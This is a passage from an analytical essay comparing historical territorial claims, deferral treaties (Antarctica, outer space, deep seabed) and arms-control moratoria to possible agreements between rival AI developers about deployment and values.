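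Spain and Portugal did not divide territory by possession alone in 1750. According to *Madrid, Treaty of (1750)*, Portugal gave up Colônia, a smuggling port on the Río de la Plata, in return for two areas on the Brazilian border. The treaty also required seven Jesuit missions, with about 30,000 Guaraní, to leave one of those areas. Many Guaraní fought rather than go. The crowns repealed the treaty in 1761, five years after the main fighting. WordDisk's *Treaty of El Pardo (1761)* attributes the repeal to the difficulty of marking a border through such a vast, undeveloped area, and notes that Spain also had a new king. Spain and Portugal had recognized each other's claims, but this was not enough to settle the border on the ground.

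### What the line achieved

Tordesillas still benefited its signatories. Portugal gained a legal claim to part of the Brazilian coast before it had sent anyone there, and its settlers later expanded from it. Spain sold a claim to islands that it did not control. For more than 250 years, the two crowns treated the line as something they had to interpret, trade or formally cancel, even as their subjects ignored it. An early claim can therefore help in bargaining with a rival who has accepted it, even if it cannot keep anyone else out.

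It is hard to know how much of this Portugal owed to the treaty. Portugal had the ships to reach Brazil anyway, and Spain would have had to fight to keep it out. The treaty's main effect may have been to prevent a war between the two strongest claimants while each was busy elsewhere.

Spain also kept Mexico and Peru for about three centuries, which seems to support moving first, though being first to conquer and settle was worth far more than being first to claim. Spain took and held them with soldiers, local allies, settlers and officials, and European diseases killed much of the population that might have resisted. In A's case, an announcement by B of the values its future systems will have would be a claim, while having its system in use across an economy for two and a half years would be closer to settling.

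### Effective occupation

Huber traced a growing insistence on effective occupation to the middle of the eighteenth century. Under this legal rule, title to territory requires the actual, continued exercise of authority there. At a conference in Berlin in 1884 and 1885, European powers and others wrote a version of the rule into a treaty about the coasts of Africa. Article 34 required a state that took a new stretch of coast to notify the other signatories so that they could object. Raising a flag was no longer enough, the German Federal Foreign Office explains, and Article 35, reproduced in Afrolegends' *The Berlin Conference 1884* (2017), required the state to establish enough authority there to protect existing rights and any agreed freedom of trade and transit.

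The stricter rule suited latecomers. According to Lumen Learning's *The General Act of the Conference*, Germany, which was new to Africa, argued that no power should have a right to territory it did not control, and France resisted.

But a state that has to occupy land to keep it has a reason to occupy it quickly. According to the Foreign Office account, the agreements led colonisation and colonial oppression to spread from the coast deep into the continent. The rule cannot fully explain this spread, because it applied only to coasts, and Lumen Learning notes that the powers often claimed land in the interior without meeting its standard. The risk is still relevant to space and AI, because an agreement to ignore mere announcements could turn a race to claim into a more dangerous race to deploy.

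### A Spanish discovery and a Dutch tax

Palmas, also called Miangas, is a small inhabited island between the Philippines and what was then the Dutch East Indies. In 1898 Spain ceded the Philippines to the United States, and the treaty boundaries included Palmas. After an American general visited the island in 1906, the United States learned that the Netherlands considered it Dutch. In 1925 the two governments agreed to send the dispute to arbitration, with Huber as sole arbitrator.

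The American case relied first on discovery. A Spanish expedition had apparently seen the island in October 1526. In 1914 the Spanish government still argued that Palmas had belonged to Spain "at least by right", because it lay within the limits of the 1493 bull and the later agreement with Portugal over the Moluccas. But the island was on Portugal's side of the 1529 line. Spain also admitted that it had found no precise record of governing the island.

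Huber was willing to suppose that, in the sixteenth century, seeing an island was enough to acquire it. He then distinguished between creating a right and keeping it. The law of 1526 determined what Spain gained that year, but to keep that right Spain had to meet the requirements of later law, which came to include effective occupation. If discovery had given Spain only an inchoate, or incomplete, title, Spain had to complete it by occupying the island within a reasonable time, which it had not done.

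The Dutch evidence was modest. From 1677 the Dutch East India Company had made contracts with princes on the nearby island of Sangi, whose lands included Palmas. A tax table listed 88 taxpayers on Palmas, each owing one florin, and in 1896 an official delivered a Dutch coat of arms to the local headman. The record had long gaps, and in 1895 islanders told a Dutch official that no European had ever been there. Huber found the evidence sufficient because Spain had neither governed the island nor protested against Dutch authority in the area for more than two centuries. He held that even the beginning of a Dutch occupation would have outweighed a discovery left unused for so long.

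### An island claimed from a ship

Clipperton, an uninhabited Pacific island some 700 miles from Mexico, is the best case for moving first. The award, *Sentence arbitrale au sujet du différend entre la France et le Mexique* (1933), recounts that a French naval lieutenant, Victor Le Coat de Kerwéguen, claimed it on 17 November 1858. He wrote a declaration aboard a merchant ship about half a mile offshore, stating that the island belonged to Napoleon III and his heirs for ever. A few of the crew managed to land, but the ship left after three days without anyone having put up a sign of French sovereignty. The French consulate in Honolulu informed the Hawaiian government and had the declaration printed in a local newspaper.

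France then did nothing visible on Clipperton for almost forty years. In November 1897, a French warship found three men there collecting guano for a San Francisco company under an American flag. The United States disclaimed any right to the island, but a Mexican gunboat arrived in December and its crew replaced the American flag with Mexico's. Mexico argued that Spain had discovered Clipperton, owned it under the papal bull and passed it on to Mexico.

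King Victor Emmanuel III of Italy, the arbitrator, found no proof that Spaniards had discovered Clipperton, or that Spain or Mexico had exercised authority there before 1897. France had therefore been free to claim it in 1858. He held that a state normally takes possession by setting up an organisation that can enforce its rights, but that empty land can be an exception. In the English wording given by Roach (2011), the occupation is complete if such land is at a state's "absolute and undisputed disposition" from the moment the state appears there. France did not lose the island by neglecting it afterwards, because it had never intended to give it up.

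Time reported that Mexico had kept a garrison on the island before the award in January 1931, although the island could not support life. France's claim, based on a visit of a few days in 1858, still prevailed over the later garrison. But France had faced no competition for 39 years after its declaration, and Mexico had agreed to arbitration, both of which would be unlikely if the prize were very valuable.

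### Denmark, Norway and the empty coast

The Permanent Court of International Justice took a similar view of eastern Greenland in 1933. Denmark had colonies on the island's southwestern coast and one outpost in the east, where Norwegians hunted along a largely empty shore. According to the judgment, published by WorldCourts, the two countries first tried to defer the question of ownership. In 1924 they signed a twenty-year convention that allowed landing, hunting and weather stations on most of the eastern coast, and each reserved its position on sovereignty.

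This arrangement broke down after six years. In 1930 Norway gave police powers to some of its hunters there, and Denmark began a three-year research programme that Norway suspected was also preparation for colonisation. On 30 June 1931, Norway asked Denmark to agree that neither country would perform any act of sovereignty while the convention lasted. Agreeing would have undermined Denmark's argument that it already owned the whole island, so it refused and proposed going to court instead.

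On 10 July, Denmark wrote that it would take no surprise action as long as Norway took none. The same day, Norway announced that it had occupied part of the coast, and explained that it had done so because of its legal position in the coming case. This pre-emption failed because the judges considered who had been sovereign on the day of the occupation, and decided that it was Denmark.

A state that relies on continued authority instead of a treaty must show that it intends to act as sovereign and has exercised some authority. The judges observed that courts had often accepted "very little" exercise of authority in thinly populated places if no other state could make a better claim. No state had disputed Denmark's claim to Greenland until 1921.

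Denmark had worked to secure that lack of opposition. Cavell (2008), in *Historical Evidence and the Eastern Greenland Case*, describes Denmark's approaches to other governments between 1915 and 1921. The United States, which wanted to buy the Danish West Indies, agreed in 1916 not to object to Danish control of all Greenland. France, Italy, Japan and Britain consented in 1920. Norway's foreign minister, Nils Ihlen, had said in 1919 that his government would make no difficulties, and the court ruled that his statement bound Norway.

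Documents later found in Canadian archives show that Danish officials did not believe they already owned all of Greenland. They feared that the United States or Britain might claim the north, and Cavell finds "a strong element of bluff" in their diplomacy. Dionisio Anzilotti, a dissenting judge, had suspected as much in 1933. Denmark still won because, before formally declaring sovereignty in 1921, it had obtained the consent of the powers most able to take Greenland. Spain had obtained the consent of the pope and Portugal, but not of the other states that were about to build ocean-going fleets.

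### The people already there

The people who lived on the land were not parties to any of these arrangements. The World History Encyclopedia notes that the negotiators at Tordesillas ignored local populations and their borders. According to *Berlin Conference*, no African society had a representative in Berlin. On Palmas, the islanders' taxes helped prove Dutch sovereignty, but Huber's instructions allowed him to choose only between the Netherlands and the United States.

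In theory, states could acquire land by occupation only if it had no sovereign. Ørebech argues in *Terra nullius, Inuit Habitation and Norse Occupation* that indigenous groups with their own social and political organisation may be an obstacle to such an acquisition. Colonial powers could often disregard this obstacle because their courts gave the groups no standing.

The consequences for these people often outlasted the claims. Spain lost the American mainland in the nineteenth century, but independence did not restore the societies that conquest had destroyed, and most people in the former colonies still speak Spanish. The effects of an early choice can therefore last after it loses legal force. A later government could repeal an AI constitution or cancel a claim in space and still be unable to undo what had happened in the meantime.

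### What made claims last

Claims survived when the claimant could keep others out, when it maintained some presence, or when those able to contest the claim accepted it. France kept Clipperton with almost no presence because nobody else came. Spain's title to Palmas failed because Spain had no presence there. In the earlier calculation, a bare announcement should therefore get a low value of s, the chance that an early choice lasts. A should worry less about B declaring ownership of an asteroid than about B acquiring the means to stop others from reaching it.

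The record of these claims is limited evidence. The three rulings concerned remote places where the governments were willing to accept a judge's decision, while force or private bargains settled far more territory. Values also differ from land, because B's choice of a constitution does not by itself stop A from choosing another.

Space is closer to the Clipperton case because it is empty. A court that applied the same reasoning might accept a very small presence there as enough to support a claim, as it might have for some of the Antarctic claims that states agreed to leave undecided. But the Outer Space Treaty forbids states from acquiring territory in space by claiming or occupying it. Machines could also make a presence much cheaper to maintain. Huber thought Spain had probably neglected Palmas because it was small and far from a province that Spain had only partly subdued. A country whose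 robots could repair and copy themselves would have less reason to neglect a distant possession.

Rivals may also find it harder to notice an AI developer taking control. Huber thought a state could not govern inhabited territory in secret for long, and he wanted rivals to have had a reasonable chance to discover this. An AI developer's rivals may have no such chance while its most capable models are unreleased.

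The comparison fails most seriously if the first mover could enforce its claim at once. Spain's rivals had decades to build fleets and found colonies, and Spain could not stop them. A state with a decisive strategic advantage could keep everyone else out from the first day, without needing their recognition or fearing a later change in the law, so the failure of Tordesillas is no evidence that such a claim would fail. If B were close to that position, A could not count on ignoring B's claim later in the way that France ignored Spain's.

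## Agreements that left ownership undecided

Denmark and Norway put off deciding who owned eastern Greenland in 1924, but Norway occupied part of it in 1931. Neither had agreed to ignore what the other did on the coast in the meantime, so every new patrol or research station looked like preparation for a claim. States have since deferred ownership of Antarctica, outer space and the deep seabed for much longer. The seabed agreement is now under strain because the United States, which never joined it, has begun processing applications to mine there.

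### Antarctica

By the mid-1940s, seven states had claimed parts of Antarctica: Argentina, Australia, Britain, Chile, France, New Zealand and Norway. The British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlapped on the peninsula nearest South America. In 1952 an Argentine party at Hope Bay fired a machine gun over the heads of Britons trying to land. In 1955 Britain applied to the International Court of Justice, but Argentina and Chile would not accept the court's jurisdiction. The United States and the Soviet Union had claimed nothing, recognised nobody else's claims and kept the right to make their own.

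These nine states and three others signed the Antarctic Treaty on 1 December 1959. Under Article IV, a state does not give up its existing claim or recognise any other state's by signing. While the treaty is in force, nothing anyone does can support or weaken a claim, and no state may make a new claim or enlarge an existing one.

The Antarctic Treaty's rule about later acts, which the Greenland convention lacked, suspends the principle of effective occupation. Building a base does not strengthen Argentina's title, so Chile does not need to build one nearby.

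The claimants accepted the Antarctic Treaty because they kept their claims without having to win the dispute over them, and the two superpowers accepted it because they could work anywhere on the continent. All twelve signatories had already tried a similar arrangement during the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, when their scientists worked in Antarctica on the informal understanding that the research would not affect anyone's claim. The treaty added a ban on military bases and nuclear explosions, and it lets each original signatory send inspectors to any station at any time.

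No state has made a new claim since, and the treaty survived the war that Britain and Argentina fought over the Falkland Islands in 1982. But the claimants still behave like owners. Argentina sent families to its Esperanza base, where the first birth on the Antarctic mainland took place in 1978. In 2012 Britain named part of its claim Queen Elizabeth Land, and Argentina protested. Such acts have no legal effect while the treaty lasts, but they might strengthen a claim if it ended, and the claimants seem to be preparing for that.

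The Antarctic Treaty did not cover mining. In 1988, after six years of talks, the parties adopted a convention that would have allowed it under strict conditions. Australia and France then refused to ratify the convention, and it never took effect. In 1991 the parties signed a protocol in Madrid that bans all mineral activity except scientific research.

This ban has no expiry date, although people often say it expires in 2048. From that year, any of the parties with a vote can call a conference to review the protocol. The ban could be lifted only if three quarters of the voting parties ratified the change, including all 26 that had a vote in 1991, and binding rules on mining were in force. If the conference adopted a change that did not take effect within three years, a dissatisfied state could withdraw on two years' notice, so the earliest exit by this route is 2053.

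### Outer space

In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union were racing to the Moon, and neither knew who would land first. Each could lose if the other won and claimed it, so they agreed in the Outer Space Treaty that no state would. Moorhouse similarly recommends making deals about AI before either side knows who will win. No state had a claim in space to protect, so they could rule out ownership instead of freezing a dispute. Article II bars "national appropriation by claim of sovereignty, by means of use or occupation", or by any other means. A state therefore cannot gain ownership of any part of the Moon by keeping a base there, however long it stays.

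The treaty also leaves every state free to use outer space, and it contains no rule about who owns material that somebody digs up. Supporters of mining compare it to fishing on the high seas, where crews own their catch even though nobody owns the water. Opponents reply that ice in a lunar crater does not replenish itself as fish do, so a company that removes all of it has appropriated the only thing that made the crater worth having. Practice so far supports private ownership of small amounts. The United States and the Soviet Union both kept the rocks they brought back, and in 1993 Sotheby's sold a fifth of a gram of Soviet Moon samples for $442,500.

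A second treaty, the Moon Agreement of 1979, would have explicitly deferred the matter. Its parties declared lunar resources the common heritage of mankind and promised to set up a system for managing them when extraction was about to become feasible. The United States, Russia and China never joined.

In 2015, Congress passed the Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act, which allows American citizens to own and sell what they extract from the Moon or an asteroid, subject to the country's international obligations. Congress stated in the Act that the United States was not claiming sovereignty over any celestial body. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan later passed similar laws.

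In 2020 the United States and seven partners signed the Artemis Accords, non-binding principles that more than fifty countries have since accepted. The signatories affirm that extracting resources is not in itself national appropriation. They also plan temporary "safety zones" around their operations, where others should coordinate with them to avoid harmful interference. The best lunar sites are a few sunlit ridges near polar ice, and a zone around one could keep rivals away almost as well as a border would. China and Russia have not signed, and they plan a lunar base of their own.

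No government has openly broken Article II's ban on claiming territory in almost sixty years, but the states most likely to mine first have begun to settle the question of resources among themselves.

### The deep seabed

Parts of the ocean floor beyond national waters are covered with polymetallic nodules, lumps of rock that contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, proposed treating this seabed as the common heritage of humankind, and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea adopted the idea in 1982. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) explains that no state may claim any part of this seabed or its resources, and that states must share the benefits of mining fairly. The International Seabed Authority, to which all parties to the convention belong, controls mining on humanity's behalf. The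 convention ruled out national ownership but postponed many of the detailed decisions about how to mine and how to divide the proceeds.

Poorer countries accepted this because it gave them a share in something they could not reach. Companies would get sites that no other member's company could contest. The convention also contained rules on navigation and coastal waters that many governments wanted.

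The United States did not sign the convention because President Reagan objected to its seabed rules. It already had a law for licensing its own miners, the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act, which Congress had passed in 1980 as an interim measure while the talks continued, according to Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026). Other states softened the seabed rules in 1994, but the Senate has never approved the convention.

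The Authority has issued 31 exploration contracts to 21 contractors (Center for Biological Diversity, *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium*, 2026), but it has still not finished the mining code, the rules for commercial extraction. In 2021 Nauru used a clause that gave the Authority two years to complete the code, and the Authority missed the deadline. *New deep sea mining rules lack consensus despite US pressure* (Bottollier-Depois, 2025) described a draft of 107 regulations that was far from final. A year later, delegates were still divided over liability for damage, the rights of coastal states and the price of environmental harm. They asked for a new timetable to discuss in 2027.

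By July 2026, 46 countries supported a moratorium or precautionary pause on deep-sea mining until scientists know more about the deep sea. But waiting has also slowed that research. Contractors' surveys are a major source of the environmental data these countries want, and many contractors have spent far less on exploration than they planned, which they blame on the lack of rules.

### The outsider stops waiting

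In March 2025 The Metals Company (TMC), a Canadian firm, announced that its American subsidiary would apply to mine under the 1980 act. On 24 April President Trump ordered agencies to speed up such permits. In January 2026 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which handles them, changed its rules so that a company can apply to explore and to mine at the same time. NOAA cited a "vast improvement in the technological capability for deep seabed mining", as quoted in TMC's *TMC Welcomes NOAA Rule Modernizing Deep-Seabed Mining Permits for U.S. Companies* (2026).

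TMC's subsidiary applied the next day for about 65,000 square kilometres of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, between Hawaii and Mexico. It had asked for 25,000 in 2025. Legal 500 notes that TMC's subsidiaries in Nauru and Tonga already hold contracts from the Authority for part of this area, and that three other companies have applied to explore in the zone.

The process is less advanced than headlines suggest. Investing News Network's *NOAA Approves TMC's Second Deep-Sea Mining License* (2026) reports that NOAA certified an application to explore another tract of 122,000 square kilometres. Certification only starts the environmental review, and in July American delegates told the Authority that their government had approved no applications. Conservation groups sued over the certification in September, arguing in the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting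 of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) that NOAA had withheld documents from the public.

The application that would allow commercial mining had not reached even that stage by late November 2026. TMC expected NOAA to decide on certification by mid-December, according to Boursorama's *Metals Company prévoit une décision de certification pour la demande consolidée*. An environmental impact statement and more public comments would follow. Earlier in the year, TMC hoped to have its permit by the end of March 2027, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *TMC scores regulatory win in race to mine Pacific seafloor*. At a conference in Japan, a senior NOAA official promised the first commercial permit within 12 months, according to *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months* by the industry commentator van Dyke.

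The United States argues that mining is a freedom of the high seas. The Authority's members hold that nobody may mine there without its permission. *ISA moves to challenge US, curb mining race*, an article in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, adds that the members had agreed not to mine commercially until the main rules existed. Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, sets aside the question of who owns the nodules and argues that customary law obliges even a non-member to prevent pollution and assess the damage beforehand. Mining stirs up clouds of sediment that drift out of the licensed area.

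### A breach that everyone could see

TMC announced its plans before it applied, so there was no delay in detecting them, but the members have had difficulty responding. In January 2026 the Authority asked all 21 contractors whether anything might put them in breach of their obligations, and all of them reported no such problem. TMC's subsidiaries in Nauru and Tonga then took the Authority to the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. These are the chamber's first contentious cases, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026). On 18 July the judges ordered the Authority to clarify its inquiry for the two companies and told both sides not to aggravate the dispute.

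Two days later, the Authority's council extended the Nauru subsidiary's exploration contract. Several members stressed that this did not clear the company. Greenpeace warned that other firms could take the lack of consequences as permission. It also claimed that data gathered under the Authority's contracts had gone into the American application. TMC can therefore pursue an American permit while its subsidiaries keep their rights under the international system.

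The members also failed to agree on asking the chamber for an advisory opinion about mining by outsiders, and put the matter off until 2027. Most supported the idea in principle but wanted to choose the questions themselves. One draft question was whether members must refuse to recognise anyone's rights to minerals taken without the Authority's permission. A clear ruling that they must could hurt TMC, which PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026) describes as still looking for processing plants overseas or in the United States. The ruling would do less harm once the United States could refine the metals itself.

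So far the members have neither punished the outsider nor copied it. They all reaffirmed the Authority's exclusive right to regulate mining, and did not rush the code through to get ahead of the Americans. But applications under American law already overlap about 80,000 square kilometres that the Authority had reserved for its future mining enterprise, which is meant to let developing countries take part. One experienced delegate told Earth Negotiations Bulletin that mining without agreed international rules, once inconceivable, "can no longer be ruled out".

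### Whether there was anything to take

A sceptic could say that these agreements lasted only while there was nothing worth taking. The three cases began in different conditions:

| | Antarctica, 1959 | Outer space, 1967 | Deep seabed, 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the prize | Territory and strategic position; no minerals known to be worth mining | Prestige and military position; no commercial use for the Moon | Hopes of large profits from metals, already fading |
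| Cost of access | High, but affordable for a state with suitable ships | Enormous | High; trials had worked, but nobody mined commercially |
| Capable actors | About a dozen states | Two states | A few groups of companies |
| Late 2026 | No new claims; mining banned | No territorial claims; resources disputed | Mining code unfinished; outsider processing applications |

The seabed fits the sceptic's account best. Negotiators in the 1970s expected mining to start soon, and the country best placed to do it refused to join. Yet the value of the minerals was still doubtful in November 2026, when the United States held its first auction of seabed mineral leases, in its own waters off American Samoa. *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* (Tomassoni, 2026) reports that one company paid $6 million for 31.5 million acres, or about $47 per square kilometre. This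 was the minimum price, and nobody else bid (van Dyke, *American Samoa, Wetstone, and the Beginning of a Brand New Industry*). The nodules there look poorer than those in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, so the price is only a rough guide. Promoters value the zone's metals at $16 trillion, but PJ Media points out that this figure covers the whole region and gives investors little idea of the cost of delivering metal to a factory.

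Rivalry seems to have mattered more than proven profit. China refined 78 per cent of the world's cobalt in 2024, and Trump's order was meant to make the United States less dependent on rivals for such metals. A state may therefore stop waiting because it fears a rival, before anyone knows whether the resource is worth having.

Antarctica and space are some evidence against the sceptic. Argentina, Britain and Chile wanted the Antarctic Peninsula enough to risk a fight, and the Antarctic Treaty stopped their contest. In space, the band above the equator where satellites keep pace with the Earth's rotation has been valuable for decades. A group of equatorial countries claimed the stretches above their territory in 1976, but other states ignored them. Operators register positions through the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, mostly in order of application. States have thus shared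 out the use of a valuable resource without deciding who owns it. The Antarctic mining ban has not had a comparable test, because it has not yet required anyone to give up a profitable mine.

The number of states able to act does not explain the difference, since deferral held with two such states in space and about twelve in Antarctica. In both cases, every state then able to act had signed the agreement, but the most capable state did not join the seabed convention. Three cases are too few to prove that this explains the difference.

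Companies already earn large sums from AI, so an agreement about it would start with a more valuable prize than any of these agreements did. The Antarctic rule that nothing done in the meantime counts toward a claim would also be hard to copy. Chile can treat an Argentine base as legally meaningless and lose very little. If A and B agreed that deploying a system gave neither of them any right to set its values permanently, B's customers would still come to depend on the system B deployed.

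## Restraint agreements that held and that failed in the open

Most states gave up very little by leaving Antarctica or the Moon unowned. They give up more when they limit weapons, because they forgo something they could build now while a rival may be building it in secret. Rivals have still accepted such limits, and some lasted for decades.

### Why rivals seldom agree to limits

Two states that come out of an arms race equally strong could have saved the money they spent on it by agreeing to stay as they were. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other will cheat. A state that means to comply could remove this fear by letting inspectors go wherever they like, but Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states refuse because inspectors who can rule out a hidden weapon also learn other things, such as where the defences are weak.

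In their model, B could arm and A could watch it. In each period B can pay a cost k for a chance λ of obtaining new weapons. If the attempt does not succeed at once, A still notices it with probability τ. Let S be what both sides together save by having a deal, and G what B gains by becoming armed compared with being punished. Ignoring the small discount for one period's delay, a deal can deter B from cheating in secret when

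[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

Suppose S is 10, G is 50 and k is 1. If each attempt by B to arm has a 10 per cent chance of success, A needs at least a one in three chance of noticing it. If B can arm faster, so that the chance of success is 20 per cent, A needs an 87.5 per cent chance of noticing. Spies and satellites might be enough in the first case, but perhaps only inspectors would be enough in the second. B will not let inspectors in if they would learn so much that A would rather attack than keep the deal. In that case no deal is possible, although both sides would prefer one.

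Without this trade-off between transparency and security, a deal would always be possible in the model, however much B could gain by cheating. With good enough inspections, A would notice a breach at once and respond as quickly as it would have without a deal, so the deal would not weaken A. This assumes that A's ability to respond does not decline while the deal lasts.

Coe and Vaynman discuss Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The United States was trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The office that had hidden Iraq's weapons also guarded Saddam, so inspectors could not investigate the concealment without learning about his security. American officials took his resistance as evidence that he had weapons, and the United States invaded in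 2003.

### Battleships, 1922–36

In February 1922 Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy agreed in Washington to limit their battleships and other large warships. Britain and the United States could have equal tonnage, Japan three fifths as much, and France and Italy a third each. Japan's chief delegate, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted the lower limit partly because the Americans would also have to shrink their fleet, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. Japanese moderates also feared the cost of a naval arms race.

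The treaty included no inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually where others could see it, and the British Admiralty was confident of hearing about any new one. The same powers discussed limits on armies and air forces but agreed on none. Factories that made airliners could switch to bombers, so only inspectors could have checked such limits. Coe and Vaynman found that Britain opposed inspections because they would expose its low stocks of war material, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". If France had seen how low the stocks were, it might have stopped trusting Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

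The limits on battleships pushed competition into cruisers. In 1930 Britain, the United States and Japan extended the limits to smaller ships. The *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, reproduced by NavWeaps, also barred the five powers from starting replacement battleships between 1931 and 1936, with exceptions for France and Italy.

On 29 December 1934, Japan gave two years' notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, according to UK Parliament records. It then demanded a fleet as large as the British or American one, and negotiations failed. The U.S. Naval Institute describes American and British leaders as convinced that they would win a race, and the Los Angeles Times wrote cheerily, "So now for a naval race!" Yet despite the time Japan's notice had given them to respond, the two countries were slow to resume major building programmes, even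 after Japan refused in 1938 to give assurances about the size of its new battleships, according to *Washington Naval Arms Limitation Treaty*.

### Nuclear tests, 1958–63

The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958 without a treaty. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes how Moscow announced a halt in March. In August, President Eisenhower offered to stop for one year from the start of negotiations on 31 October if the Soviet Union also stopped. All three powers hurried to finish tests before then. Eisenhower later complained that Soviet tests had continued after the talks began (*Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, 1958).

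These promises soon became looser. In August 1959 the Soviet government said it would not resume testing unless the West did, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *ATOM TESTS*. In his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959), Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing from the new year but promised to give notice first. Both sides refrained from testing for another 20 months.

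On 30 August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it did so on 1 September. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* counts 31 Soviet tests over three months, including the largest explosion in history. American officials at the time put the number at almost fifty.

The explosions were easy to detect, but the preparations had been much harder to see. Minutes of a meeting that November, published in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*, record that Herbert Scoville, a CIA official, thought the Soviet Union had been arranging the logistics since the spring and designing weapons energetically since 1958. These preparations did not break the moratorium, which covered only the tests.

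The United States was less ready. It tested underground within about two weeks of the Soviet Union's resumption, but did not test in the atmosphere until 25 April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet Union. Its laboratories had extrapolated from their 1958 test data about as far as they safely could. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, believed that the Soviet Union had caught up in some aspects of thermonuclear weapons and perhaps moved ahead. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, argued that the United States did not have to match every Soviet advance as long as it had what it needed for its security.

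Detection alone was not enough, because American readiness had declined during the halt. One official at the November meeting suggested that under a treaty the United States should keep preparing too. Seaborg thought this was not feasible, and the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, agreed that it would be hard to prepare for something the country had promised not to do. A would face the same problem if its engineers took other jobs during a pause while B's kept designing.

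The powers then failed to agree on a complete ban because underground explosions can look like earthquakes. Burr and Montford report that the United States first wanted 20 inspections a year and that Kennedy was eventually willing to consider five or six, while Khrushchev would accept no more than three. Khrushchev admitted in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". He had some reason to be suspicious, since Eisenhower had seen inspections partly as a way to open up Soviet society.

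In August 1963 the three governments settled for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which they could monitor without inspectors. The treaty ended the superpowers' atmospheric tests, though France and China did not join and still tested in the air. It greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the arms race, because the superpowers moved their tests underground. To win the support of the American military chiefs, Kennedy accepted conditions that included better monitoring and readiness to resume atmospheric tests quickly.

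### A halt among scientists, 1974–75

Molecular biologists stopped some of their own experiments, though no law required it and no inspector enforced it. They had learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms, and some worried that they might create bacteria that resisted antibiotics or caused cancer. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to suspend certain experiments until a conference could assess the danger. The conference met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and recommended that the work continue under strict guidelines.

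Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, claim that everybody observed the moratorium. They helped organise the conference, and nobody was checking laboratories, so it is safer to say only that no breach is known. But a secret experiment would have been of little use to a scientist who wanted credit for publishing it.

The halt was also easy to keep because it lasted only seven months and led to a planned conference. Laboratory workers would have been among the first to suffer from an accident, so anyone who broke the moratorium would have endangered themselves as well as others. The scientists also faced pressure from outsiders. Time's *DOOMSDAY* describes lawyers at Asilomar lecturing them on their legal responsibilities. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg's recollection that researchers feared "crippling restrictions" if they left the matter to public debate.

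The expected hazards never appeared, and governments relaxed the rules as evidence accumulated. The scientists had given up some months of work to learn more before deciding, which is how option value is supposed to work. But Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, doubted that the method would work as well for later disputes over stem cells and modified crops, because economic interests and ethical divisions were stronger there. Recombinant DNA had not yet produced an industry in 1974, whereas AI companies that paused would have to answer to investors and paying customers.

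### Missiles and warheads, 1972–2026

Talks on freezing American and Soviet missile forces failed in 1964, but similar talks produced the SALT I agreements in 1972. Coe and Vaynman's online appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* attributes the difference to satellites, which by then could count missile silos without anyone's permission.

In the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to ban certain mobile missiles, but satellites could not reliably count them. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The negotiators eventually agreed on highly intrusive inspections, but only at listed sites, and each side allowed constant monitoring of just one missile factory. At the Soviet factory, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design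 of permitted ones. These arrangements helped make possible the 1987 INF Treaty, which eliminated a whole class of missiles. The treaty ended in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of violating it.

The last remaining limits were in New START, which took effect in 2011. The Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026) lists them as 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers in total for each side. Russia suspended its participation in inspections after invading Ukraine. In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep the main limits for another year, but President Trump did not formally respond, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

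Trump wanted a better agreement that included China. According to Reuters' *'New Start' nuclear treaty expires, removing key constraints on Russia and US*, China has refused to negotiate because it has about 600 warheads, while Russia and the US have around 4,000 each. Experts told Reuters that Russia and the US could each deploy hundreds more warheads within a couple of years.

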